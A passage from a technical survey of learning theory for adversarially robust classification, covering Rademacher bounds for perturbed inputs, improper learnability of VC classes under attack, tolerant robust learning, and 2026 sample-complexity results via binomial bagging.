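Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extend the result to attacks limited in any $\ell_s$ norm. The factor $d^{1/q}$ becomes $\max(d^{\,1-1/s-1/p},\,1)$, again with a matching lower bound. For $d=3{,}072$, the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, the factor takes these values:

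| Attack limited in | Weights limited in $\ell_1$ | Weights limited in $\ell_2$ | Weights limited in $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | 55 | 3,072 |

Rademacher bounds for perturbed inputs imply that the penalty on the weights during training should match the expected attack. An $\ell_2$ penalty is enough to avoid dependence on the input dimension under an $\ell_2$ attack, but only an $\ell_1$ penalty avoids it under an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

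An $\ell_1$ constraint helps only if a good classifier has few large weights. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates, the signal is spread over all of them, so the best weight vector has an average margin of 100 per unit of Euclidean length but only about 1.25 per unit of $\ell_1$ norm. Relative to the margin, the attack adds $0.5\,r/\sqrt m$ under the $\ell_2$ constraint and $0.4\,r/\sqrt m$ under the $\ell_1$ constraint, which is only slightly less. If a single coordinate carried the whole signal, the added term would be 100 times smaller under the $\ell_1$ constraint than under the $\ell_2$ constraint.

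### The size of the added term

With the usual CIFAR-10 radius $r=8/255\approx0.031$ and 50,000 training images, an $\ell_2$ constraint gives

$$\frac{rW\sqrt d}{\sqrt m}\approx\frac{0.0314\times55.4}{223.6}\,W\approx0.008\,W$$

before constants. Under an $\ell_1$ constraint, it is about $0.00014\,W$.

The ordinary complexity is much larger than the $0.008\,W$ that the attack can add. If a typical pixel has the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an image has Euclidean length of about 28, compared with 1.7 for the perturbation. The ordinary term can then reach $0.12\,W$, and the attack adds at most 6%. The loss of margin on the training data matters more. The attacker can lower every training margin by up to $1.7\,W$, so a classifier with smaller margins fits its training set badly under attack. Khim and Loh separate out this effect for the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf(x))$. In their bound, the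 attack increases the training loss by $r\|w\|_1$ times the fraction of training examples whose margin under attack is below 1.

The bound also does not reproduce the gap in sample sizes that Schmidt and colleagues found in the Gaussian model. With 10,000 coordinates, noise of 6 and radius 0.25, the $\ell_2$ version needs several hundred examples to drop below 1, with or without the attack, whereas the sample mean needed one example without the attack and five with it. This is because a uniform bound must hold for every classifier of a given weight norm, including ones far worse than the sample mean.

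Yin and colleagues tested the dependence on dimension on MNIST, in a setting where the added term grows relative to the ordinary one. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 random images at three resolutions, with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. They kept the Euclidean length of every image the same by merging each block of four pixels into one with the root of the sum of their squares, or by splitting each pixel into four of half its value. The longest possible perturbation still doubled at each step, from $14r$ to $28r$ to $56r$. The robust generalization gap widened with the number of pixels, as the theory predicts. An $\ell_1$ penalty narrowed it, both for the linear classifiers and for a four-layer network trained on the full dataset. The plots show only the gap, which can narrow because a penalized model fits its training data less well, so they are weaker evidence that the penalty lowers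 robust error on new images.

### Why networks resist the same argument

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst perturbation. For a network with even one hidden layer, finding it means maximizing a non-concave function. Awasthi and colleagues note that checking robustness at a single input is NP-hard in general.

The lack of a formula also breaks the standard proofs for deep networks. One such proof, layer peeling, removes the last layer, bounds the complexity of what remains and repeats the step until only a linear function is left. The inequalities chain together because the sample stays the same at each step. Under attack, the worst input for a ten-layer network depends on all ten weight matrices, so removing the last layer changes that input. The complexity of the nine-layer network is then measured on different points from the ten-layer network's, and the inequalities no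 longer chain together.

An attack adds a dependence on dimension for networks too. Yin and colleagues consider networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms (the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector) with a product of at most $M$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the complexity is at least of order $M\,r\sqrt{d/m}$. Bartlett and colleagues had earlier proved a bound for the setting without attacks, in terms of weight norms, that depends on dimension only logarithmically.

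### Replacing the worst case with something computable

Khim and Loh avoid searching for the worst input by giving the adversary more power than it has. Their tree transform turns a network into a tree in which the adversary can perturb the input separately for each path from input to output. The worst perturbation for each path has a formula, and the transformed network's loss is never below the true worst-case loss. For a network with $l$ hidden layers, the complexity of the transformed class is a product of weight norms times roughly $\sqrt{l/m}$, with no explicit dependence on width.

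Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units that both compute $\max(x,0)$, with output weights $2$ and $-1$. For positive $x$ the network outputs $x$. At $x=1$ and $r=0.1$, a real adversary can lower the output to 0.9. In the tree-transformed network, the adversary can lower the first unit's input to 0.9 and raise the second's to 1.1, which gives $2\times0.9-1.1=0.7$. The transformed network therefore loses three times as much margin as the real one. This gap appears whenever paths with opposite signs partly cancel, as they routinely do in trained networks.

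Yin and colleagues build their surrogate loss from a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices solvable in polynomial time. The program gives an upper limit on how far the attack can shift the difference between two class scores. Their generalization bound covers networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLU, the function $\max(t,0)$). If the sum of absolute weights in the first layer is limited, the bound depends only logarithmically on the input dimension, as the linear result would suggest.

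Both surrogates give valid upper bounds on robust error for new data, but their training term is the surrogate loss, which adversarial training does not minimize. A network can have robust training error near zero and surrogate loss near 1, which makes the bound vacuous. For the same reason, neither surrogate controls the robust generalization gap. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection against every surrogate approach. It also criticizes a 2021 bound by Gao and Wang, which uses the loss under the fast gradient sign method. That bound assumes that the gradient of the loss never falls below some fixed size, and it grows without limit as that size approaches zero. The bound applies only to this one-step attack.

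### Bounds on the true worst-case loss

Awasthi and colleagues analyze the true worst-case loss, first for a single ReLU unit and then for networks with one hidden layer. Their bound for general activations that are smooth enough grows with the input dimension. A finer version depends on the training data through the adversarial growth function, which they introduce. Neither bound extends to deeper networks.

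Xiao and colleagues use covering numbers to give a bound for networks of any depth. A covering number is the size of the smallest list of functions such that every function in the class is within $\zeta$ of one on the list, measured on the training sample. A class with small covering numbers has low Rademacher complexity.

Building such a list requires comparing two networks, and under attack each network has its own worst input. The solution is to evaluate both networks at one shared input, called an intermediate adversarial example. Suppose networks $h_1$ and $h_2$ have worst-case losses $a$ and $b$ around some training input, with $a\ge b$. At the worst input for $h_1$, $h_1$ has loss $a$ and $h_2$ has loss at most $b$, because $b$ is its maximum. The two ordinary losses therefore differ there by at least $a-b$. So if two networks are close at every point of the perturbation set, their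 worst-case losses are also close, and the comparison doesn't require finding the worst inputs.

For the functions $wx$ with $|w|\le1$ and one training input $x=1$, a list with $\zeta=0.01$ needs about 100 functions without an attack and 110 with an attack of radius 0.1. For deep networks, Xiao and colleagues cover the weight matrices themselves rather than the outputs of each layer, since the outputs move with the attack and the weights do not. Suppose a network has $l$ layers, $N$ weights and ReLU activations, and $M_j$ limits the Frobenius norm of layer $j$ (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). For two classes and an attack in the $\ell_s$ norm,

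$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde\ell_F)\le\frac{24}{\gamma}\,\max\{1,d^{\frac12-\frac1s}\}\,(B+r)\,\sqrt{\frac{N\ln(3l)}{m}}\ \prod_{j=1}^lM_j,$$

where $B$ is the largest input, measured in the attack's norm. For one hidden layer this improves on the bound of Awasthi and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt{\log m}$.

Covering the weights makes the bound depend on the number of weights, which makes it much larger. A 16-layer network with $N=5$ million weights and $m=50{,}000$ training images has $\sqrt{N/m}=10$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10, the bound for this network is about 27,000 before multiplying by the weight norms and dividing by the margin.

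| Bound | Training loss in the bound | Networks covered | Explicit growth with network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khim and Loh | Tree-transformed network | Any depth | Square root of depth |
| Yin and colleagues | Semidefinite relaxation | One hidden layer | Logarithm of the largest layer |
| Awasthi and colleagues | True worst case | One hidden layer | Square root of the number of first-layer weights |
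| Xiao and colleagues | True worst case | Any depth | Square root of the number of weights |

The dependence on the number of weights may come from the proof rather than the attack. The lower bound of Xiao and colleagues is only of order $(B+r)\prod_jM_j/\sqrt m$, with no factor for width or depth. They prove it using a network with identity activation, which is a linear classifier. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) derives upper bounds that match those of Bartlett and colleagues for unperturbed inputs, using a covering number that holds uniformly over the perturbed samples.

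For some classes, one can show directly that the attack increases complexity only a little. *Does Order Matter* (2026) treats the Lipschitz class, all functions that change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, with squared loss. The worst prediction within the attack radius is either the highest or the lowest value that the function takes there. Both of these, as functions of $x$, are also in the class. Each robust loss is then the larger of two ordinary losses from the class, which at most doubles the complexity. This argument fails for networks with limited weight norms, because the lowest value of a two-layer network around each input is generally not the output of another two-layer network. The Lipschitz class is also so large that, in 3,072 dimensions, its complexity shrinks roughly like $m^{-1/3072}$ with the number of examples $m$, so 50,000 examples reduce it by less than 1%.

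### Weight norms after adversarial training

Xiao and colleagues trained 88 VGG networks, convolutional image classifiers with 11 to 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training at radius 8/255. For each network they computed the part of the bound that depends on training, which is the product of the layers' Frobenius norms divided by the margin at the 5th percentile of the training examples. This ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training because the weights were larger and the margins somewhat smaller.

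The 19-layer network on CIFAR-10 had these errors:

| Training | Ordinary test error | Robust training error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.45% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 26.34% | 0.02% | 58.92% |

The ordinary network has a robust generalization gap of zero only because its robust error is 100% on both training and test data. The adversarially trained network has a robust gap of 58.9 points and an ordinary gap of 26.3 points, which equals its ordinary test error because its ordinary training error is zero.

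Larger weights are consistent with the finding that adversarial training also hurts ordinary generalization, but they cannot explain why a network's robust gap is 2.2 times its ordinary gap, since both gaps are measured with the same weights. Xiao and colleagues attribute that difference to the factors in the adversarial bound that do not depend on training. The ratio of those factors to their counterparts in the ordinary bound is greater than the width of the widest layer, which is at least 3,072 here because the input counts as a layer. Without the width factor, the ratio is $\sqrt{\ln l}\,(B+r)/B$, or about 1.8 for 19 layers. That is closer to 2.2, but nearly all of it comes from the depth factor $\sqrt{\ln l}$, and the attack radius contributes only about 3%. The bounds therefore explain the difference qualitatively at best.

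Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, tests the role of the norms more directly. Stronger decay reduced both the norms and the robust gap, which was narrowest at settings between 0.003 and 0.007. It also raised the training error, which at 0.009 reached 90%, the rate of random guessing among ten classes. The smallest norm product that adversarial training reached was $6.0\times10^{12}$, compared with $1.9\times10^{12}$ for ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues suspect that networks with small weights cannot fit adversarial examples, but they leave testing this to larger experiments. Stability bounds, which depend on the training procedure instead of the weight norms, are another way to study the gap.

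For the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the bounds exceed $10^9$. An error rate is never above 1, so these bounds guarantee nothing about the networks. Collecting more images would not help in practice. The complexity term shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so bringing it below 1 would take about $10^{18}$ times as many images, even if the weight norms stayed the same. Xiao and colleagues regard tighter norm-based bounds as an open problem for ordinary training too.

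## Is every learnable class still learnable under attack?

The Rademacher bounds rest on uniform convergence. For some classes and perturbation maps it fails at every sample size, and RERM can fail with it. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, worked out what remains learnable. Their two main theorems concern constant-in-the-ball robust error, and $d$ again means the VC dimension:

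- For some class with $d=1$ and some perturbation map, no proper learner succeeds, even when a classifier in the class has zero robust error.
- For every class with finite $d$ and every perturbation map, some improper learner succeeds, in both the realizable and the agnostic setting.

A learner succeeds under attack if it meets the PAC guarantee with robust error in place of ordinary error. Every PAC learnable class remains learnable in this sense, though some require an improper learner. This learnability result does not carry over to exact-in-the-ball error.

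### Classifiers with hidden errors

The counterexample starts with points whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Take the points 10 and 20 on a line and an adversary who can move an input by at most 1. Every classifier in the class outputs 1 almost everywhere, and 0 only at a few hidden places near the two points:

| Classifier | Outputs 0 only at | Robust at 10 | Robust at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
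| A | nowhere | yes | yes |
| B | 10.1 | no | yes |
| C | 20.1 | yes | no |
| D | 10.2 and 20.2 | no | no |

The VC dimension is 1 because no two classifiers share a hidden place. To shatter two inputs, the class would have to give them all four combinations of labels. If one of the inputs is not a hidden place, every classifier outputs 1 there. If both belong to the same classifier, like 10.2 and 20.2, they always get the same label. If they belong to different classifiers, like 10.1 and 20.1, no classifier outputs 0 at both.

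The table contains every combination of "robust" and "not robust" at the two points, so the class of robust losses shatters them. The same construction works for any number of points. With 10 points, it uses 1,024 classifiers and 512 hidden places around each point. The robust losses then shatter all 10 points, while the VC dimension of the classifiers is still 1.

Montasser and colleagues make a proper learner that sees $m$ examples fail by taking $3m$ points and keeping only the classifiers that are robust at exactly $2m$ of them. The data distribution is uniform over some $2m$ of the points, all labeled 1. One classifier in the class is robust at exactly those points, so the task is robustly realizable.

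With $m=1$ there are three points, 10, 20 and 30, and three classifiers, each vulnerable at one of them. Suppose the distribution covers two of the points and the single training example is 10. The learner can rule out the classifier that is vulnerable at 10, but it cannot tell whether the other point is 20 or 30. Half the time it chooses wrongly and gets a robust error of 1/2, so its expected robust error is 1/4.

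More examples do not help if the number of points grows with them. With $m=1{,}000$, the distribution covers 2,000 of 3,000 points, and the sample contains about 787 different ones. A proper learner has to output a classifier that is vulnerable at 1,000 points. It can choose all of these from the 2,213 points it has not seen, but 1,213 of those belong to the distribution, and the sample does not show which. On average, 548 of the vulnerable points are among the 2,000 that the distribution covers, so the learner has a robust training error of zero but an expected robust error of about 27%. Montasser and colleagues prove for every $m$ that some such distribution gives a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

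Without an attack, learning on the same points needs no data, because every classifier labels all 3,000 correctly. The training labels are all 1, so the learner's only information is which points have appeared.

### One class for all sample sizes

A class built for 1,000 examples can still be learned from more. About 21,200 examples would include all 2,000 points with 95% probability, and RERM would then find a robust classifier. The theorem needs a single class for which no sample size is enough, so Montasser and colleagues combine the classes for $m=1,2,3,\dots$, each on its own group of points. They also make every classifier output 0 at the points of all the other groups. Otherwise, a learner could succeed by choosing a classifier from another group, which would have no hidden errors near the points it is tested on.

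The VC dimension is still 1. Two points from the same group always get the same label, and two from different groups never both get 1. No classifier outputs 1 at a point in one group and 0 at a hidden place in another, because any classifier that errs at the hidden place also outputs 0 at the point.

Given enough examples, RERM succeeds on any fixed distribution in this construction. But it fails in the distribution-free sense, because for every sample size $m$ there is a distribution on which $m$ examples are too few. The result applies to every method that returns a member of the class, whatever surrogate loss or penalty it uses, including adversarial training with a perfect optimizer.

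These classifiers are artificial, since each one errs only at isolated points. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the classes defined by particular neural network architectures have the same problem. Linear classifiers do not have this problem, because an attack does not change their VC dimension.

### Why uniform convergence breaks

In ordinary learning, uniform convergence follows from a bound on the number of ways a class can label the training points. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $m \ge d$ points in at most $(em/d)^d$ ways. For large $m$ this is far below $2^m$, so the class cannot fit arbitrary noise. Under attack, the loss at a training point $x$ depends on the classifier's labels throughout $U(x)$. If $U(x)$ is infinite, the lemma does not bound the number of loss patterns.

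The Rademacher complexity bound fails in the same way. For every $m$, the robust losses on $m$ different points from the group built for $m$ examples can take every pattern of zeros and ones. The complexity is therefore always 1/2, and the bound on the robust generalization gap exceeds 1.

The failure of uniform convergence does not by itself make the task hard. A majority vote of any three different classifiers from the right group has zero robust error, because at most one of the three outputs 0 at any given perturbation. The vote usually lies outside the class, so a proper learner usually cannot output it. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, shows more generally that if the adversary had to fix its perturbation before an RERM classifier was drawn at random, that classifier would rarely err there. A single RERM classifier fails because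 the adversary can look for its particular errors.

### The 2019 learner

Montasser and colleagues turn this observation into an algorithm for any class of finite VC dimension. In the realizable setting, the algorithm uses boosting to combine classifiers that are only somewhat better than chance into an accurate vote, and it limits how many training examples the final vote depends on.

1. It runs RERM on every subset of $n$ training examples, where $n$ is of order $d$, and keeps all the resulting classifiers.
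2. It takes all perturbations of all training examples, which may be an infinite set, and groups together those on which the kept classifiers vote identically. The dual VC dimension $d^*$ limits the number of groups to at most $(e^2m/d)^{dd^*}$, up to constants in the exponent. The learner keeps one representative of each.
3. It puts weights on the representatives and looks for a kept classifier with weighted error below 1/3. One always exists. By ordinary PAC theory, some $n$ representatives are enough to ensure that every classifier in the class that is correct on them has error below 1/3. RERM on the training examples they came from yields such a classifier, because it is correct on all perturbations of those examples.
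4. It raises the weight of the representatives that the chosen classifier got wrong and repeats the search. After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of representatives, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are correct on each one. The majority vote then has zero robust error on the training sample.
5. It replaces the full vote with a vote of order $d^*$ of these classifiers. The dual VC dimension ensures that some choice of this size changes the share of correct votes by less than 1/18 on every input at once. Since $5/9-1/18=1/2$, the majority is still correct.

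Anyone who knows the class and the RERM rule can rebuild this vote from about $d$ training examples for each of about $d^*$ voters. Such a rule is a sample compression scheme, and its guarantee doesn't need uniform convergence over the class. Suppose that $s$ of the $m$ examples determine the classifier. The other $m-s$ examples then act as fresh test data, and the elimination argument for a finite list of classifiers applies. The list has at most $m^s$ entries, one for each ordered choice of the $s$ examples, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ a vote with no robust training errors satisfies

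$$R_U(\hat h)\le\frac{s\ln m+\ln(1/\delta)}{m-s}.$$

With $s=20$, $m=10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the robust error is at most 1.9%.

With $s$ of order $dd^*$, the number of examples needed for robust error $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{dd^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{dd^*}{\varepsilon}+\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\delta.$$

For linear classifiers, $d^*$ is about $d$, so the main factor, $dd^*$, is about $d^2$. In the worst case $d^*$ is $2^{d+1}-1$, which for $d=10$ gives $dd^*=20{,}470$, compared with 10 in the ordinary bound. Montasser and colleagues asked whether this exponential dependence was necessary, and in 2026 Montasser proved a bound linear in $d$.

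In the agnostic setting, the learner uses RERM to find the largest subset of the sample on which some classifier in the class makes no robust error, then boosts the realizable learner on that subset. This requires about $1/\varepsilon$ times as many samples as the realizable setting, up to logarithmic factors.

The algorithm is useful mainly as a proof, because it calls RERM on the order of $m^d$ times, or $10^{30}$ times for 1,000 examples and $d=10$. It also needs time and memory of order $m^{dd^*}$ for the boosting weights.

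Finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. Suppose the class contains every possible classifier, so $d$ is infinite, and the adversary may replace any input with any other. Then only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and in the realizable setting one example is enough to identify the correct one.

### Finite perturbation sets

RERM works again if each input has at most $k$ perturbations. The robust losses on $m$ training examples then depend on the labels of at most $mk$ inputs, and Sauer's lemma limits how many ways the class can label them. A class with $d=1$ can label $N$ inputs in at most $N+1$ ways. If the adversary may rotate an image by any whole number of degrees from $-30$ to $30$, then $k=61$, and the robust losses can shatter $m$ images only if $2^m\le61m+1$, which fails from $m=10$ onward. Six images can be shattered using hidden places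 like those in the table above. For $d=1$, the largest possible VC dimension of the robust losses is therefore between 6 and 9, whereas with infinite perturbation sets the VC dimension can be arbitrarily large.

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, treat this setting as a zero-sum game between the learner and an adversary with $k$ possible corruptions of each input. They prove that a sample size of order

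$$\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big(kd\,\log^{3/2+\alpha}(kd)+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

is sufficient in the agnostic setting, for any $\alpha>0$. An earlier result by Feige and colleagues had covered only finite classes, with $1/\varepsilon^4$ in place of $1/\varepsilon^2$. For binary labels, the algorithm of Feige and colleagues needs only an ordinary ERM routine, which it calls repeatedly while it plays out the game.

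Counting with Sauer's lemma gives a better dependence on $k$, because the VC dimension of the robust losses is at most of order $d\log k$. Montasser gives a sample complexity of $d\log k/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, for a single RERM call in the realizable setting. The difference is large for images. CIFAR-10 stores every color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attack of radius 8/255 allows at most 17 values in each of 3,072 coordinates. The perturbation set therefore has up to $17^{3072}$ members, about $10^{3780}$. A bound proportional to $k$ is useless at that size, but $\log_2 k$ is only about 12,600, so a bound proportional to $\log k$ requires many examples but not an absurd number.

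For some classes, a proper learner needs a number of examples proportional to $\log k$, as Montasser and colleagues note, because the number of hidden places in the construction grows exponentially with the sample size. To defeat a proper learner with 10 examples, the construction uses 30 points, about 30 million classifiers and about 10 million hidden places around each point. The perturbation sets of CIFAR-10 images are large enough for this construction only up to about 4,500 training examples, fewer than the 50,000 in the dataset.

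### Tolerance in the radius

The choice of 8/255 as a radius is itself somewhat arbitrary. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, therefore let the learner compete with a weaker benchmark. The adversary can move inputs by at most $r$, but the learner only has to match the best robust error that the class achieves at the slightly larger radius $(1+\gamma)r$:

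$$R_r(\hat h)\le\inf_{h\in H}R_{(1+\gamma)r}(h)+\varepsilon.$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, a learner attacked at radius 8/255 must do about as well as the best classifier in the class does when attacked at radius 8.8/255.

This relaxation makes it possible to prove a guarantee for perturb-and-smooth, a method that practitioners already used. The learner moves each training example to random nearby positions, trains an ordinary classifier on the result, and gives each new input the classifier's majority label over the input's neighborhood. The hidden errors in the counterexample don't affect these predictions, because a single wrong point never changes the majority around it. Ashtiani and colleagues also prove that the method can fail when $\gamma=0$.

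On a line with $r=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the training procedure might spread each example evenly over the interval of length 2.2 around it. An adversary moves a test input by up to 1, and the smoothed classifier then takes a majority vote of the ordinary classifier's predictions over the interval of length 0.2 around the new position. This short interval lies within the long one. For the vote to be wrong, the ordinary classifier must be wrong on at least half of the short interval, and so on at least 1/22 of the long one. By Markov's inequality, an ordinary error of $\varepsilon/22$ on the perturbed training distribution therefore guarantees a robust error of at most $\varepsilon$.

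In $p$ dimensions the same fraction is $\frac12(1+1/\gamma)^{-p}$, so with $p=10$ the ordinary error has to be about 50 billion times smaller than $\varepsilon$. The sample size in the theorem has the same form. It is of order $d\,(1+1/\gamma)^{O(p)}/\varepsilon$, where $p$ is now the doubling dimension, meaning that $2^p$ balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball. The sample size grows only linearly in $d$, but the guarantee applies only when some classifier in the class has zero robust error at the larger radius.

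Ashtiani and colleagues remove both limitations with a second learner, which adds random perturbation and smoothing to a compression scheme. In the agnostic setting, it needs about

$$\frac{d\,p\,\log(1+1/\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, up to logarithmic factors. This has the same form as the finite-set bound with $k=(1+1/\gamma)^p$, which is roughly the number of balls of radius $\gamma r$ needed to cover a ball of radius $r$. For 3,072 coordinates and $\gamma=0.1$, the logarithm of this $k$ to base 2 is about 10,600, close to the 12,600 obtained from counting whole-number color values.

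Tolerance does not make proper learning possible in general. If the points in the counterexample are so far apart that even their larger perturbation sets do not overlap, the robust classifier has zero error at radius $(1+\gamma)r$, but a proper learner still cannot identify it. Ashtiani and colleagues mention follow-up papers that identify properties of a class that make RERM, sometimes with a simple modification, sufficient in the tolerant setting. Perturb-and-smooth works for any class of finite VC dimension and needs only one ordinary training run, but every prediction requires a vote over many nearby inputs.

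## Does robustness cost extra data in the worst case?

Two preprints from August and September 2026 prove that, in the distribution-free worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more data than non-robust learning. The best earlier general bound, for the 2019 learner of Montasser and colleagues, has the dual VC dimension $d^*$ as a factor and can therefore be exponential in the VC dimension $d$.

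### An optimal learner for each class and attack

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found a learner that is within a constant factor of the best possible for every pair of class and perturbation map. They wanted a complexity measure specific to the pair because the VC dimension can greatly overestimate the number of examples needed. Suppose inputs have infinitely many features, the class contains all linear classifiers through the origin, and the adversary can change every feature except the first 20. The VC dimension is infinite, but a robust classifier has to ignore the features the adversary controls, so a learner can drop them and needs only on the order of 20 examples.

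Their learner extends the one-inclusion graph, a tool from ordinary learning. For thresholds and three points on a line, the possible labelings from left to right are 000, 001, 011 and 111. The graph has one vertex for each labeling and an edge between any two that differ at a single point, so it is a chain. The ordinary learner gives every edge a direction in advance. If it knows the labels of two points and both labels are possible for the third, it predicts the label at the end to which the edge points. It therefore errs at a point only if that point's edge leads away from the true labeling. In a class of VC dimension $d$, the edges can be directed so that every vertex has at most $d$ outgoing edges. The learner then errs on at most $d$ of $n$ points when predicting each from the others, so its expected error is at most $d/n$.

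Under attack, the learner receives a perturbation $z$ instead of the original point. Two perturbations of the same input can produce different graphs and so different predictions, which is a robust error. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro therefore build one graph for all inputs. Its vertices are all datasets of size $n$ that some classifier in the class fits with zero robust error. An edge joins two datasets if they share $n-1$ examples and their remaining examples have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. With the best choice of edge directions, the learner's worst-case expected robust error after $2n-1$ examples is at most four times the lowest that any learner can reach with $n$ examples. Montasser's thesis gives the key lemma that any learner with low robust error yields a good choice of directions.

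The graph also defines a dimension that is finite exactly when the class is robustly learnable under that perturbation map. The realizable sample complexity is this dimension divided by $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro conjectured that the VC dimension bounds this dimension for every perturbation map but could not prove it, so the exponential bound remained the best known in terms of $d$.

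The 2022 paper also gives an example in which local learners fail. These learners, which include adversarial training and the 2019 learner, know the perturbation sets of the training examples but not those of other inputs. In the example, the adversary can reach each ambiguous point from exactly one of two neighbors with opposite labels. A learner that knows the perturbation map gives each ambiguous point the label of that neighbor and needs no data. A local learner has to guess wherever it has seen neither neighbor, and its expected robust error is at least 1/6 for some perturbation map, whatever the sample size. The class in this example has infinite VC dimension, so the example left open whether a local learner could be optimal in terms of $d$ when $d$ is finite.

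### The 2026 bounds

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that for every class of finite VC dimension $d$, every perturbation map and every distribution, an improper learner with $m$ examples achieves, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_U(\hat h)\le R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right),$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest robust error in the class and $C$ is a universal constant. In the realizable setting $R^*=0$, so order

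$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples are enough for robust error $\varepsilon$. In the agnostic setting, order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of $R^*$.

These are the rates of ordinary learning. No learner can improve on them for all perturbation maps at once, because the maps include the trivial one, $U(x)=\{x\}$, under which robust learning is ordinary learning. For a particular map, the number of examples needed can be much smaller, as in the example with 20 features. Hanneke and Shaeiri list an exact characterization of this number for each pair as an open problem.

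The bound also covers cases between the realizable and agnostic settings. With $d=10$, 95% confidence and 130,000 examples, the excess over $R^*$ is of order 0.0001 if $R^*=0$, 0.001 if $R^*=0.01$ and 0.005 if $R^*=0.25$.

Montasser published the realizable bound slightly earlier, using a different algorithm and proof, which settled the 2022 conjecture. His agnostic bound has an extra factor of $\log^2 m$. The realizable result also improves two bounds for restricted attacks. If each input has at most $k$ perturbations, it removes the factor $\log k$, which is about 12,600 in base 2 for CIFAR-10 images at radius 8/255. In the tolerant setting, it removes the dependence on dimension. Both improvements require an improper learner.

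The two groups worked independently, and both disclose that AI models, including versions of ChatGPT, contributed to the ideas behind the proofs. The realizable bound has two different proofs, which is good evidence that it is correct, and one of them is short enough to check by hand. The sharper agnostic bound has only one proof, which uses a lemma from another 2026 preprint.

### Binomial bagging

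Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of the data and lets the resulting classifiers vote. In the version of Hanneke and Shaeiri, called binomial bagging, each resample keeps every training example with probability 1/2. The exact algorithm goes through all possible resamples:

1. For each of the $2^m$ subsets $A$ of the $m$ training examples, run RERM on $A$ to get a classifier $h_A$.
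2. For any input $x$, compute the score $b(x)$, the fraction of these classifiers that answer 1.
3. Output 1 if $b(x)\ge\frac12$ and 0 otherwise.

Twenty examples already require about a million RERM runs, so this version exists for the proof. A random selection of subsets can replace it.

The central step is a leave-one-out bound. Take any $m$ examples that some classifier in the class labels robustly. Remove one example, run binomial bagging on the others, and let the adversary attack the resulting vote at the removed example. Repeat this for every example, and let $q$ be the number of times the attack succeeds. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that $q\le60d$, however large $m$ is. The proof counts subsets:

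1. For each of the $q$ examples where the attack succeeds, pick one perturbation $z_i\in U(x_i)$ that the vote trained without example $i$ gets wrong. These points are the witnesses, and they stay fixed from here on.
2. The voters in that vote come from the $2^{m-1}$ subsets that omit example $i$, and at least half of them are wrong at $z_i$. That is at least a quarter of all $2^m$ subsets. On average, then, a random subset yields a classifier that is wrong at $q/4$ or more of the witnesses.
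3. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets yield a classifier that is wrong at $q/5$ or more of the witnesses. If fewer did, the average would be below $\frac1{16}q+\frac{15}{16}\cdot\frac q5=\frac q4$.
4. RERM makes no robust mistake on its own training examples, because the sample is robustly realizable. A classifier that is wrong at $z_i$ must therefore come from a subset that omits example $i$. If it is wrong at $r$ particular witnesses, its subset omits all $r$ of those examples, and only a fraction $2^{-r}$ of subsets do so. Any single pattern of $q/5$ or more errors thus accounts for at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of the subsets.
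5. If $q\ge d$, Sauer's lemma limits the number of error patterns on the $q$ witnesses to $(eq/d)^d$. The subsets from step 3 are at least 1/16 of the total, so $2^{q/5}\le16\,(eq/d)^d$.
6. At $q=60d$ the left side is $4096^d$ and the right side is about $16\cdot163^d$. For $d=1$ these are 4,096 and about 2,610, and the difference grows with both $d$ and $q$. The inequality therefore fails from $q=60d$ onward, which leaves only smaller values of $q$.

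Sauer's lemma works here because we only need to count the labelings of $q$ points, whereas it gave no useful bound for RERM when the perturbation sets were infinite. One witness per example is enough because the adversary attacks the whole vote, so the witness doesn't depend on which subset produced which voter.

### From removed examples to fresh data

A fresh example and $m$ training examples are $m+1$ draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the fresh one. Binomial bagging trained on $m$ examples therefore has expected robust error at most $60d/(m+1)$.

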